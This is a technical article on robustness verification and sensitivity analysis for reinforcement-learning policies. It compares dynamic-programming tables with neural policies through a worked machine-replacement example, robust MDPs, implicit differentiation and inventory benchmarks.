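# Robustness verification and sensitivity analysis of neural policies trained by reinforcement learning

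## Policies stored as tables and policies stored as networks

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state of a system. Policies range from the very simple rule a thermostat follows to the complicated one in an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer. Since the 1950s, operations researchers have computed policies by dynamic programming, which fills in a table with one action per state. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error in a real or simulated environment, often produces a neural network instead. The network takes a description of the state and returns an action.

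Anyone who deploys a policy needs to know how it behaves when a sensor reads slightly high or a part wears faster than the model assumed. A policy is robust if its behaviour stays acceptable under every disturbance in a stated set. Verification means proving that a property holds for every input or trajectory in a stated set, or finding a counterexample that violates it. Sensitivity is how much an action, a value or an optimal policy changes when an input or a model parameter changes. Operations research and control theory have long had methods for analysing tables and simple linear controllers. Several of these methods fail on networks because policies stored as networks are produced differently from policies stored as tables.

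### The decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that this action leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards when the system starts in s and follows that policy.

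A recurring example is a machine that is either good (G) or worn (W). Running it in G earns 10 and leaves it worn with probability 0.3. In W, the owner can run it, which earns 4 and leaves it worn, or replace it, which costs 8 and gives a good machine in the next period. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow: value now equals reward now plus γ times expected value next. For the policy that replaces in W, it gives two equations in two unknowns:

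V(G) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.7 V(G) + 0.3 V(W)]

V(W) = −8 + 0.9 V(G)

Their solution is about 61.7 in G and 47.6 in W. An owner who never replaces the machine gets only 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 starting from W and about 56.2 starting from G.

Once the policy is fixed, no choice of action remains, and the machine moves between its states at random, in a process called the induced Markov chain. Under the replacement policy, the machine spends about 77% of periods in G, a figure that depends on both the policy and the wear probability. The policy and its environment form a closed loop, in which each action affects the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) illustrates the term with cruise control. A closed-loop system adjusts the accelerator for hills and wind, while an open-loop system holds it in one position.

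### How a table comes with a proof

Policy iteration, one form of dynamic programming, computes the value of a starting policy and then looks for a state where a different action would yield more. Suppose the owner starts by never replacing. Replacing a worn machine once would yield −8 + 0.9 × 56.2, about 42.6, which is more than the current value of 40, so the algorithm switches the entry for W. The new values are 61.7 and 47.6. Running the worn machine for one more period would now yield 46.8, which is less than 47.6, and the algorithm stops.

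The final values v(s) prove that the policy is optimal. For every state s and action a, v(s) is at least r(s, a) plus γ times the expected v of the next state.

| State and action | Right-hand side at v(G) = 61.73, v(W) = 47.56 | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| G, run | 10 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 61.73 + 0.3 × 47.56) = 61.73 | 0 |
| W, replace | −8 + 0.9 × 61.73 = 47.56 | 0 |
| W, run | 4 + 0.9 × 47.56 = 46.80 | 0.76 |

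Any v that satisfies every inequality is an upper bound on what any policy can earn. Applying the inequality t times shows that v(s) is at least the expected reward of the first t steps plus a remainder multiplied by γᵗ, which vanishes as t grows. The replacement policy attains the bound because the inequalities in its own two rows hold with equality, so no policy does better. The optimal value is the smallest v that satisfies all the inequalities. As *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, the whole problem is therefore a linear programme, which any standard solver can handle.

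Checking such a proof is much easier than finding it, and the check does not rely on the program that found the proof being correct. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) used this in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. Programs that analyse MDPs can have bugs and make rounding errors, so they had one such program output a certificate with each answer, which is a set of numbers that a second, simpler program checks state by state. They proved that the certificates are sound in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks mathematical proofs mechanically. The certificates cover the probability of reaching a target state and the undiscounted reward collected on the way. Without discounting, the Bellman equation can have spurious solutions, so some certificates need an extra set of numbers that bound each state's distance from the target. *Formally Verified Approximate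 Policy Iteration* (2024) addresses the same problem with a machine-checked proof of the solving algorithm itself.

All of this applies to the model. If the true wear probability is not 0.3, the table may not be optimal for the owner's machine, though sensitivity theory can often show how far the true probability must be from 0.3 before the best action changes.

### How policy gradient works, and what it leaves unproved

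A neural policy has no entries to fill in. It has weights, written θ, which determine the probability π(a | s, θ) of each action in each state. Policy gradient methods estimate how the average return would change with each weight, and move the weights a little in the direction that raises it. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the standard formula:

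gradient of V(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of [∇ log π(a | s, θ) × Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards. The average is over actions drawn from the policy and over states weighted by how often the policy visits them, with discounting. Actions with a high Q become more probable. The transition probabilities P do not appear in the formula, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses as a practical advantage that the gradient can be estimated from sampled trajectories alone, without the Bellman equation. However, avoiding the Bellman equation also means losing the proof, which consisted of the Bellman inequalities.

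The machine's policy can also be stored as a "network" with one weight, which sets the probability p of replacing in W. At p = 0.5, the values are about 60.5 in G and 45.9 in W. In W, Q is 46.4 for replacing and 45.3 for running, so following the gradient increases p. The gradient also contains the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, so p rises slowly near 1. At p = 0.99, the value in G is 61.716, compared with 61.732 for the optimal table. Distinguishing the two policies by average simulated return would take a great many runs.

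The return is not a concave function of the weights, so gradient ascent may stop short of the optimum. Agarwal and colleagues note that the usual guarantee covers only convergence to a stationary point, where no small change of weights improves the return to first order. They also show that, with exact gradients, ordinary gradient ascent eventually converges to the optimum if the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action. For these policies, a variant called natural policy gradient comes within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) iterations, which is 2,000 for γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise assumes exact gradients for its results on these methods.

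The guarantee weakens when a network replaces the separate parameters. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent the optimal policy, so training can at best match the best policy the network can represent. *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026), for example, proves that a neural policy converges to constrained stationary points. Even this result requires keeping the weights inside a bounded set by projecting them back after each update.

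One could still try to check a network after training. The advantage of an action is its Q minus the value of the state, and the performance difference lemma expresses the gap between two policies as a weighted average of advantages. So a policy is optimal if no action in any state has a positive advantage. These are the same inequalities as for the table, and for the machine there are three of them. A large problem has too many states to check, and the network's value in each state can usually only be estimated.

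### What "implicit" means

Researchers use networks mainly because a table would often be too large. Landers and Doryab put the number of states in Go at about 10¹⁷⁰, and most robots have continuous states, which no finite table can list exactly. A neural policy is implicit, meaning that one can query it for an action at any state but cannot read its actions from a list.

A network policy also acts in states that training never reached. In a table, the entry for an unvisited state keeps its starting value, and an inspector can find it. In a network, every weight affects the output in many states, so training on the visited states also changes the actions in all the others. Suppose the machine had a wear gauge running from 0 (good) to 1 (worn), and training used only those two readings. The trained network would still return an action at 0.5, and another at 7 if the gauge broke, although the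 training data would have set neither action directly.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, allows a rare direct comparison between a table and a network. Its table, computed by dynamic programming, covers seven variables, such as the distance and heading of the other aircraft, and scores five possible advisories at each of 120 million grid points. Even after heavy thinning, the table takes over 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, to train a network to reproduce the table's scores, reducing storage to 2.4 MB. With an ordinary squared-error objective, the network matched the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time, because the best and second-best scores are often close and a small error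 reverses their order. An objective that penalised such reversals more heavily raised this to 90–94%.

In simulated encounters the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, probably because it smooths over artefacts of the grid. Not all of the disagreements were therefore harmful, but whatever dynamic programming had established about the table's choices no longer applied where the network chose differently, so justifying the network required new evidence.

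### What can go wrong, and what one can ask about it

A disturbance can enter the closed loop in three places. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of test tasks, define each of them separately:

- **The observation.** The policy receives an altered state instead of the true one. If the machine's sensor always reads "good", the owner never replaces, and the value of a good machine drops from 61.7 to 56.2.
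- **The action.** The environment executes something other than what the policy chose. If half of all replacement orders fail and the worn machine runs on instead, the value is about 60.5, the same as for the half-trained policy with p = 0.5.
- **The environment's dynamics.** The transition probabilities or rewards differ from those in training, as when the machine wears out with a probability other than 0.3.

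Robustness to one of these does not imply robustness to the others. A policy that performs well under sensor noise may perform badly on a heavier robot. It also matters whether the disturbance is random or chosen by an adversary as the worst case in a set, since a policy can perform well on average under noise and still fail on a single input.

Then there is the matter of what one wants to know. One question is whether a stated property holds, for instance that two aircraft never come within some distance of each other. A second is how likely failure is. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) keeps these apart: searching for any failure is one task and estimating the probability of failure is another, with the search for the most likely failure as a third. One counterexample refutes a claim of safety but does not reveal whether to expect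 such a failure daily or once a century. The remaining question is what the behaviour depends on, meaning which inputs and which parameters. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, accordingly treats explainability as a subject alongside failure analysis and reachability. (The reachable set consists of all states the closed loop can be in after a given number of steps from a given set of starting states.)

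A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a violation. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

Many useful verifiers are sound but not complete because they use an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain every true outcome and is easier to compute than the exact set. If the larger set contains no collision, the true set contains none either. If it does contain a collision, that collision may lie outside the true set, so the result is inconclusive. Model checking explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms the property or returns a violating run. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with falsification, which only searches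 for violations, so failing to find one does not prove that the property holds.

### Why safe steps do not add up to a safe run

The most developed verifiers for networks check one decision at a time. A typical property is local robustness, which means that the network chooses the same action for every observation within a small distance of a given state. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that a policy with this property in every state may still violate safety over a long horizon, as errors compound.

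The machine example shows one way this happens. A policy that always runs the machine is as locally robust as a policy can be, because no change of observation alters its action. That action is stable but wrong, because after ten periods the machine is worn with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, about 97%, and it then stays worn.

Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose a proof guarantees that, near the centre of its lane, a car's steering error moves it sideways by at most 5 cm per step. Forty 5 cm errors in the same direction would put the car two metres off centre. Whether the policy steers back in time depends on its actions at the displaced positions, which the proof did not cover. Conversely, a verifier that checks one decision at a time will flag a very bad action even in a state that the closed loop never enters.

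A proof about the whole run must cover every call to the network, with each action affecting the next input. Landers and Doryab point out that verifying t consecutive calls of a network with n nodes amounts to verifying one network with t × n nodes, so the worst-case work grows from 2ⁿ to 2ᵗⁿ. For a tiny network of 20 nodes, that is about a million cases for one decision and about 10⁶⁰ for ten.

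## Sensitivity theory for Markov decision processes

The numbers in a Markov decision process are estimates. The owner of the machine may have estimated its wear probability as 0.3 from a few dozen machines and taken the replacement cost of 8 from last year's invoice. If one of these numbers is wrong, the policy will earn more or less than the owner expects, and another policy might do better. For a tabulated policy, methods from operations research can compute both effects exactly.

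### Ranges within which a policy stays optimal

The value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. Let r list the reward that the policy earns in each state, and let P be the matrix of transition probabilities of its induced Markov chain. The Bellman equation is then V = r + γPV, which gives

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of the inverse is an expected number of visits to a state, discounted in the same way as rewards. Under the replacement policy, a machine that starts in G makes 7.87 discounted visits to G and 2.13 to W. The owner pays for a replacement at each visit to W, so V(G) falls by 2.13 for every extra unit of cost.

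*Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters* (Tan and Hartman, 2011) combines this formula with the Bellman inequalities to find how much a reward can change before the policy stops being optimal. For the machine, the only relevant inequality compares replacing in W with running for one more period. At a replacement cost of 8, its slack is 0.76. Each extra unit of cost reduces the slack by 0.29, so replacing stays optimal up to a cost of about 10.59.

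In a larger problem, every alternative action in every state has its own inequality. Tan and Hartman let each reward depend linearly on several uncertain parameters, compute the limit that each inequality puts on a parameter, and keep the tightest limit in each direction, which gives an exact range. The table shows the ranges for the machine's three rewards and for the wear probability, which needs a slightly different calculation.

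| Parameter | Estimate | Replacing stays optimal | Effect on V(G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | 8 | up to 10.59 | −2.13 per unit |
| Earnings of a good machine | 10 | down to 8.93 | +7.87 per unit |
| Earnings of a worn machine | 4 | up to 4.76 | none |
| Wear probability | 0.30 | up to 0.389 | about −1.0 per 0.01 |

The earnings of a worn machine have no effect on the policy's value, because the policy never runs a worn machine. But if those earnings are 19% higher than the owner thinks, replacing the machine is no longer the best action. An analyst who looked only at the value would miss this.

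Tan and Hartman's example is a shop that orders stock. Demand in each period is zero, one or two items with equal probability. An order costs an estimated $40, and the backlog penalty is an estimated $100. The optimal policy restocks to three items whenever one or fewer remain. It stays optimal if the true order cost is anywhere from 46% below the estimate to 4% above it. If the cost is higher than that, the shop should wait when it has one item left.

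An error larger than the 4% margin does not necessarily cause a large loss. If the order cost were 10% above the estimate, waiting with one item left would beat ordering by about $1.11 each time. By the performance difference lemma, a shop that kept the old policy would lose at most 1.11 / (1 − 0.9), or about $11, out of a total value of about $824.

Because several estimates may be wrong at once, Tan and Hartman also compute a joint tolerance, the largest percentage by which all the parameters can be off together without changing the optimal policy. For the shop it is about 2%. For the machine's three rewards it is 5.6%, although the most restrictive of them could be off by 11% on its own. If the parameters may also vary from one period to the next, the tolerance stays the same or shrinks.

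### Errors in the transition probabilities

Write p for the wear probability. It sits inside the matrix that the formula inverts, so the value is not linear in p:

V(G) = (10 − 7.2p) / (0.1 + 0.09p)

Replacing a worn machine is optimal as long as V(W) is at least 40, the value of running the worn machine forever. This condition holds for p up to 0.389. When p rises from 0.30 to 0.31, V(G) falls from 61.7 to 60.7.

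On each visit to G, a small increase in p moves that much probability from G to W in the next period, and W is worth 14.2 less than G. With 7.87 discounted visits to G, the value falls at a rate of 0.9 × 7.87 × 14.2, or about 100 per unit of p (1.0 per 0.01).

*First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (Kern, Simroth and Zähle, 2020) develops a general version of this derivative for finite-horizon problems. It replaces the transition probabilities P with a mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q describes something the model left out, and differentiates the optimal value with respect to ε. The motivation came from logistics, where planners have little data on unlikely events and often ignore them. The derivative shows which of these events are worth adding to the model.

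Suppose that running a good machine carries a one-in-a-thousand risk per period of an accident that ends the process with a loss of 1,000. The derivative predicts that V(G) falls by 7.5, and solving the extended model gives a fall of 7.4. This risk lowers V(G) about as much as increasing the wear probability from 0.30 to 0.38.

Kern and colleagues give one derivative for an owner who keeps the old policy and another for an owner who re-optimises after the change. The two derivatives are equal when one policy is strictly best, because that policy stays best after a small enough change. They differ at p = 0.389, where replacing and not replacing are equally good. Raising p by another 0.01 costs 0.89 if the owner keeps replacing and 0.27 if the owner stops.

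When an analyst also has a probability distribution for the parameters, *Sensitivity Analysis in Sequential Decision Models* (Chen, Ayer and Chhatwal, 2017) proposes a policy acceptability curve, which plots confidence in the recommended policy against stakeholders' willingness to accept it. The paper concerns medical decisions, where standard sensitivity analysis would require evaluating every possible sequence of decisions, typically trillions. Chen, Ayer and Chhatwal observe that most medical studies based on MDPs therefore do not examine confidence in the policies they recommend.

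One could draw such a curve for the machine by varying the loss its owner would tolerate. If p is uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.5, replacing is optimal with probability 63%, within 2 of the best achievable V(G) with probability 74%, and always within 6.8 of it.

### A bound on the effect of model error

Often the analyst knows only that the model is roughly right. A standard result, the simulation lemma, bounds how much the value of a fixed policy can change as a result. Let V be the policy's value under transition matrix P and V̂ its value under P̂, with the same rewards. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

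V − V̂ = γP̂(V − V̂) + γ(P − P̂)V

Let D be the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. The first term on the right is at most γD, because P̂ only takes averages. For the second term, let ε be the largest L1 change in a row, meaning the sum of the absolute changes in that row's probabilities. The changes in a row add up to zero, so a constant subtracted from every entry of V makes no difference. Subtracting the midpoint of V's range shows that the second term is at most γε/2 times that range. If the rewards span a range R, the values span at most R/(1 − γ). Therefore

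D ≤ γD + γεR / (2(1 − γ)), and so D ≤ γεR / (2(1 − γ)²)

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma in a similar form, with a further term for errors in the rewards.

For the machine, changing p from 0.30 to 0.31 alters two probabilities by 0.01 each, so ε is 0.02. The rewards run from −8 to 10, so R is 18. The bound is 16.2, while the true change is 1.0. Nearly all of the gap comes from the derivation, which uses a span of 180 for the values when their actual span is 14.2. With the actual span, the bound drops to 1.3. The rest of the gap is there because the bound assumes an error in every period, but the error in p matters only when the machine is in G. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) avoids this assumption at first by writing the difference in value as a discounted sum of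 one-step errors along the policy's trajectory.

A tighter derivation alone does not lower the bound much. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the smallest bound that holds for every MDP with a given discount factor, reward range and model error. For the machine, this bound is 14.9. A much smaller bound requires information about the particular problem, such as the actual range of the value function.

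Mastin and Jaillet's *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes* bounds the loss from planning with the wrong model. Dynamic programming computes a lookup-table policy from estimated probabilities, and the policy is then used in the real system. The loss is the difference between its reward and that of the best such policy. The bound is exactly twice Lobel and Parr's, because the estimation error counts once when the algorithm values the policies and again when the chosen policy runs. For the machine, the bound is 29.7, but the true loss is zero because replacing is optimal at both 0.30 and 0.31.

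### Planning for the worst case

A robust Markov decision process includes the uncertainty in the planning problem itself. Each uncertain probability may take any value in a stated set, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case value. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an adversary, conventionally called nature, chooses transition probabilities from the set. The Bellman equation gains a minimum:

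V(s) = max over a, min over P in the set, of [r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′) under P]

If the wear probability can lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35, the worst case is 0.35, because a worn machine is worth less than a good one. The value in G is then about 56.9, and replacing is still optimal. The owner is therefore guaranteed at least this value over the whole interval without changing the table.

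When the interval is wider, a robust policy's caution can reduce its reward. If p may be as high as 0.45, never replacing guarantees 51.9 in G, compared with 48.1 for replacing, so the robust policy never replaces. But if p turns out to be 0.30, that policy earns 5.5 less than the ordinary one. Tan and Hartman describe such over-caution as a drawback of worst-case policies.

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is correct only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the parameters chosen in one place do not restrict those chosen elsewhere. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, each state-action pair is independent of the others. In an s-rectangular set, actions in the same state may share a parameter, but different states may not.

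Real uncertainties are often linked, and ignoring the link can change the answer. Suppose that a replacement machine may arrive worn, with a probability q of up to 0.10, and that sturdier models wear out more slowly but arrive worn more often, so that p + q is always 0.35. The worst case for a replacement policy is p = 0.35 with q = 0, which gives 56.9 in G. A rectangular analysis also allows p = 0.35 with q = 0.10, although no such machine exists. Replacing then gives only 53.7, so never replacing appears better, with a guaranteed 54.5. An owner who followed this analysis would give up 2.4 of the value that replacing guarantees.

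Analysts accept rectangularity because it makes robust MDPs tractable. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can then solve them by dynamic programming. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard in general.

### What still holds for a neural policy

Results about the value of a fixed policy apply whether the policy is stored as a table or as a network. One can query the network in each state, build the induced Markov chain from its outputs, and apply the same formulas. For example, when the wear probability rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the value in G of the half-trained policy that replaces with probability 0.5 falls by 0.87, slightly less than for the optimal table. Worst-case evaluation also applies to networks. With the network fixed and the uncertainty set (s, a)-rectangular, only nature has choices to make, so its problem is an ordinary MDP.

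The linear system has one unknown for every state, so it can be too large to solve. If the induced chain is small enough, a model checker can analyse it. Otherwise, analysts have to estimate sensitivities by sampling.

The model-error bound requires only γ, ε and R, so it applies to a network of any size, but it is often too loose to use. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, it allows a change of 99R, while the values of any two policies can differ by at most 100R. Lobel and Parr's version allows about 50R. The L1 distance is also a problem in robotics because it ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a deterministic simulator places a robot's hand one millimetre from where the real hand ends up, the simulated and real outcomes do not overlap, and ε takes its maximum value of 2, the same value as for an error of one metre.

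Optimality ranges do not apply to trained networks, because they start from a policy that satisfies all the Bellman inequalities, and a trained network usually violates some of them slightly. The policy that replaces with probability 0.99 is optimal at only one replacement cost, 10.59, where the owner is indifferent between replacing and running. One could instead compute the range in which the network's value stays within some distance of the optimum, but that requires an upper bound on the optimal value, which training does not supply.

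### Differentiating the trained weights

Several recent papers compute how the trained weights themselves would respond to a change in the model. Training ideally ends at weights θ* where the gradient of the return J is zero. If a model parameter p changes slightly, the gradient at the old weights is no longer zero, and further training would move the weights until it is. Differentiating the condition ∇θJ(θ*(p), p) = 0 with respect to p gives

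dθ*/dp = −(∇²θJ)⁻¹ ∇²θpJ

The Hessian ∇²θJ is the matrix of second derivatives of the return with respect to the weights, and it measures how sharply the return curves around θ*. The mixed derivative ∇²θpJ measures how the gradient changes with p. Implicit differentiation uses both to calculate how θ* changes with p, and is called implicit because it needs no explicit formula for θ*.

In a variant of the machine example, the owner always replaces a worn machine and chooses a maintenance effort θ between 0 and 1 for a good one. The effort costs 5θ² per period and reduces the wear probability from p to p(1 − θ). At p = 0.30, the best effort is 0.400. At that effort, the second derivative of V(G) with respect to θ is −86.1 and the mixed derivative is 98.6, so dθ*/dp is about 1.15. When p rises to 0.31, the formula gives an increase of 0.0115 in the best effort. Solving the problem again at the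 new p gives an increase of 0.0114.

The formula requires θ* to be a stationary point, in practice a local optimum, and the Hessian to be invertible. The original choice between running and replacing fails the first condition because the best policy replaces with probability 1. Finite weights can only approach that probability, so the gradient never reaches zero and the final weights depend mainly on when training stopped. A derivative also would not have predicted a change of action, because the optimal table stays the same until p reaches 0.389, where its best action switches.

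*Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) finds the same limits in a related calculation, the derivative of the best action with respect to the state. This derivative may not exist where the best action lies on the boundary of the allowed actions or where two actions tie. Where the value surface is nearly flat, the inverse of its second derivative is very large, so a tiny change in the state can move the best action far.

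Two papers with the same lead author differ on how often neural policies meet the conditions. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) assumes an isolated stationary point and an invertible Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It calls this reasonable in practice, on the grounds that policy gradient methods typically converge to stable points with non-degenerate curvature. *Gradient-Based Co-Design of Systems and Reinforcement Learning Policies with Differentiable Simulators* (Anand, Shen and colleagues, 2026) states that the weights are never exactly stationary in practice and that the Hessian is often ill-conditioned or indefinite, because networks with more weights than they need have directions in which the return hardly changes. Its remedy is to subtract a small multiple of the identity matrix from the Hessian before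 inverting it, or to discard the Hessian's smallest eigenvalues. Either step stabilizes the calculation but introduces some bias.

The 2025 paper uses the derivative to adjust a simulator in which a policy trains before it runs in the real environment. The derivative indicates how to change the simulator so that training produces a policy that earns more reward in the real environment. The most accurate simulator does not necessarily produce the best policy. The paper proves convergence under its assumptions and illustrates the method on simple simulated examples, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method.

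The 2026 paper on co-design searches for good capacities in an inventory network of 5, 10 or 20 sites, with up to 60 capacities to choose. Changing a capacity affects the outcome directly and also changes the policy that training would produce. If the designer and the policy have the same objective, apart from costs that depend only on the design, the effect through the policy is zero to first order. In the maintenance example, when p rises from 0.30 to 0.31, V(G) falls by 0.685 if the effort stays at 0.400 and by 0.679 if the owner adjusts it. So if training has brought a policy close to a local optimum, one can estimate the sensitivity of its value with the weights held fixed, without inverting the Hessian.

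The policy's response to the design matters when the design objective differs from the policy's reward. In the main experiment, the designer penalised unmet demand and the policy's reward did not. Designs found using the policy's sensitivity performed better than designs found without it at all three network sizes. However, the authors set up this experiment so that the optimal policy depended strongly on the design, and the policy network had a single hidden layer of 32 units. Including the sensitivity made each design evaluation take 4 to 12 times as long, or about 3 times as long with an iterative solver that lost some of the benefit on the largest problem. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robot body shapes, with an approximate Hessian and a simulator that cannot supply derivatives.

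These experiments test the derivative by the designs it leads to. Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, also check its numerical accuracy. Their policy controls two attackers who try to get past a defender on a grid, and the parameter that changes is how much the defender relies on its belief about which attacker holds a key. Computing exact second derivatives would require tracking the effect of a change through every later step of the game, so they stop the calculation after a chosen number of steps and prove that the resulting error shrinks as this number grows. The error bound for the sensitivity grows as the smallest curvature of the return approaches the error in the Hessian, so the guarantee is weaker where the return is flatter. On a 6 × 6 grid, where they could compute the exact values, the relative error levelled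 off near 0.1%.

On a 20 × 20 grid, they changed the defender's behaviour in six ways and used the derivative to adjust the attackers' weights without retraining. In all six cases, the adjusted policy earned between 0.21 and 0.66 more on average than the unadjusted one. After further training, this advantage persisted in several cases and narrowed in others. The derivative therefore gave a useful direction for adjusting the weights even when the changes were fairly large, from 0.2 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, it does not give a range of changes within which the adjusted policy is guaranteed to perform well. The method also needs the transition probabilities and their derivatives, which policy gradient training does not.

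## Comparisons with known optimal policies in inventory and maintenance

For some inventory problems, theory or dynamic programming gives the exact optimal policy. Researchers can train a network on such a problem without using that policy, then compare the network's average profit and individual orders with those of the optimal policy.

### The base-stock rule

Consider a shop that can restock every morning with immediate delivery. A sale earns 4 more than the item cost, so a missed sale loses 4, and an item left over in the evening costs 1 to hold. Adding one more item to the morning stock gains 4 if demand exceeds the stock and loses 1 if it does not. The shop should therefore keep adding items until the stock reaches the level S at which

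P(demand ≤ S) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, S is 80. The optimal order is

order = max(S − stock, 0)

This is the base-stock or order-up-to rule. A shop with 30 items left orders 50, and one with 31 orders 49, so the order plotted against the stock is a straight line with slope −1 until it reaches zero at S. The rule is optimal here because demand has the same distribution every day, deliveries arrive at once and orders carry no fixed charge. It earns an average of 160 a day, 40 less than the shop would earn if it could foresee demand.

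### A network that was not told the rule

*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) trained one network to place a shop's orders for 40,000 simulated products with different prices, costs and demand. The network received each product's prices, costs, current stock and last 32 demands, but not the true demand distribution or the form of the optimal rule.

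Training used a differentiable simulator. Because demand does not depend on what the shop orders, the simulator can replay a recorded sequence of demands under any policy and calculate exactly how a small change in each weight would affect total profit. Ordinary policy gradient methods estimate this effect from randomly chosen actions.

On 100,000 new products, the network earned an average of 4,548.95 per period. The optimal base-stock policy, which used each product's true demand distribution, earned 4,567.58, so the gap was 0.41%. A third policy fitted a gamma distribution (the correct family) to the same 32 demands and ordered up to the level this implied. It earned exactly as much as the network, which suggests that the gap comes from having to estimate demand. But the third policy does not make the best possible use of the 32 observations, because it treats the fitted distribution as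 exact.

The network's ordering rule was examined by fixing a product's prices, costs and demand history, varying its stock and recording the orders. For three random products, the graphs of orders against stock were almost perfectly straight lines with slope −1. If a policy has this shape, its order at zero stock equals its order-up-to level, so a single query gives the level. The levels found this way for 1,000 random products were generally close to the optimal ones, but less so for products with more variable demand. The straight line alone is weak evidence of a good policy, since networks trained on as few as three products also produced it but had poor order-up-to levels.

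A level can also be clearly wrong without much effect on profit. In the example shop, a level that is k items too high or too low costs k²/40 a day. Ordering up to 75 or 85 instead of 80 therefore reduces profit by only 0.39%. The same error increases the cost of missed sales and leftover stock by 1.6%, so percentage gaps in profit and in cost are not comparable.

### When theory gives only the shape of the optimum

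If deliveries take several periods and customers do not wait for out-of-stock items, no simple ordering rule is optimal. Theory still shows that one extra unit, whether on the shelf or on its way, should reduce the new order by between zero and one unit, and that the reduction should be larger for units ordered more recently.

Maggiar and colleagues trained a separate network for each delivery time from 2 to 7 periods. The networks earned more than a standard heuristic that used the true demand distributions, by 0.29% at the shortest delivery time and 3.79% at the longest. Yet in some states a network ordered more when it had more stock, which an optimal policy never does. Maggiar and colleagues attribute this partly to training that concentrated on the small region of states the policy normally visits.

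*Maintenance Optimization for Asset Networks with Unknown Degradation Parameters* (Verleijsdonk, Drent and colleagues, 2024) studies groups of machines that share the fixed cost of sending out an engineer. It proves that the optimal replacement policy also has thresholds, meaning that if replacing a component is optimal at some level of wear, it is optimal at every higher level. Computing the thresholds exactly is intractable for a large group, so the paper compares its neural policies with heuristics, one of which has two thresholds. In rules of this kind, the higher threshold typically triggers a visit, and the lower one determines which other components the engineer replaces on the same trip. The neural policies outperformed the heuristics in simulations and on data from X-ray filaments.

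An analyst can find a neural policy's replacement thresholds in much the same way as order-up-to levels, by raising the wear of one machine while holding the others fixed and noting where the action changes from waiting to replacing. Repeating this for different levels of wear on a second machine produces a map to compare with the heuristic's two thresholds. If the policy goes back to waiting at a higher level of wear, it violates the theorem and is not optimal. Each map covers only two machines, so with ten machines it holds the wear of the other eight constant.

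### Earlier comparisons with dynamic programming

When delivery times are short, dynamic programming can solve the lost-sales inventory problem, in which customers do not wait for out-of-stock items. Zipkin published optimal costs for a set of such problems in 2008, and researchers later used them to test deep reinforcement learning. In 2021, Gijsbrechts and colleagues applied A3C, a general-purpose policy gradient method, to six of them. They tried about 250 combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings, such as step size, chosen before training. The policy from the best run on each problem still cost 3.0% to 6.7% more than the optimum.

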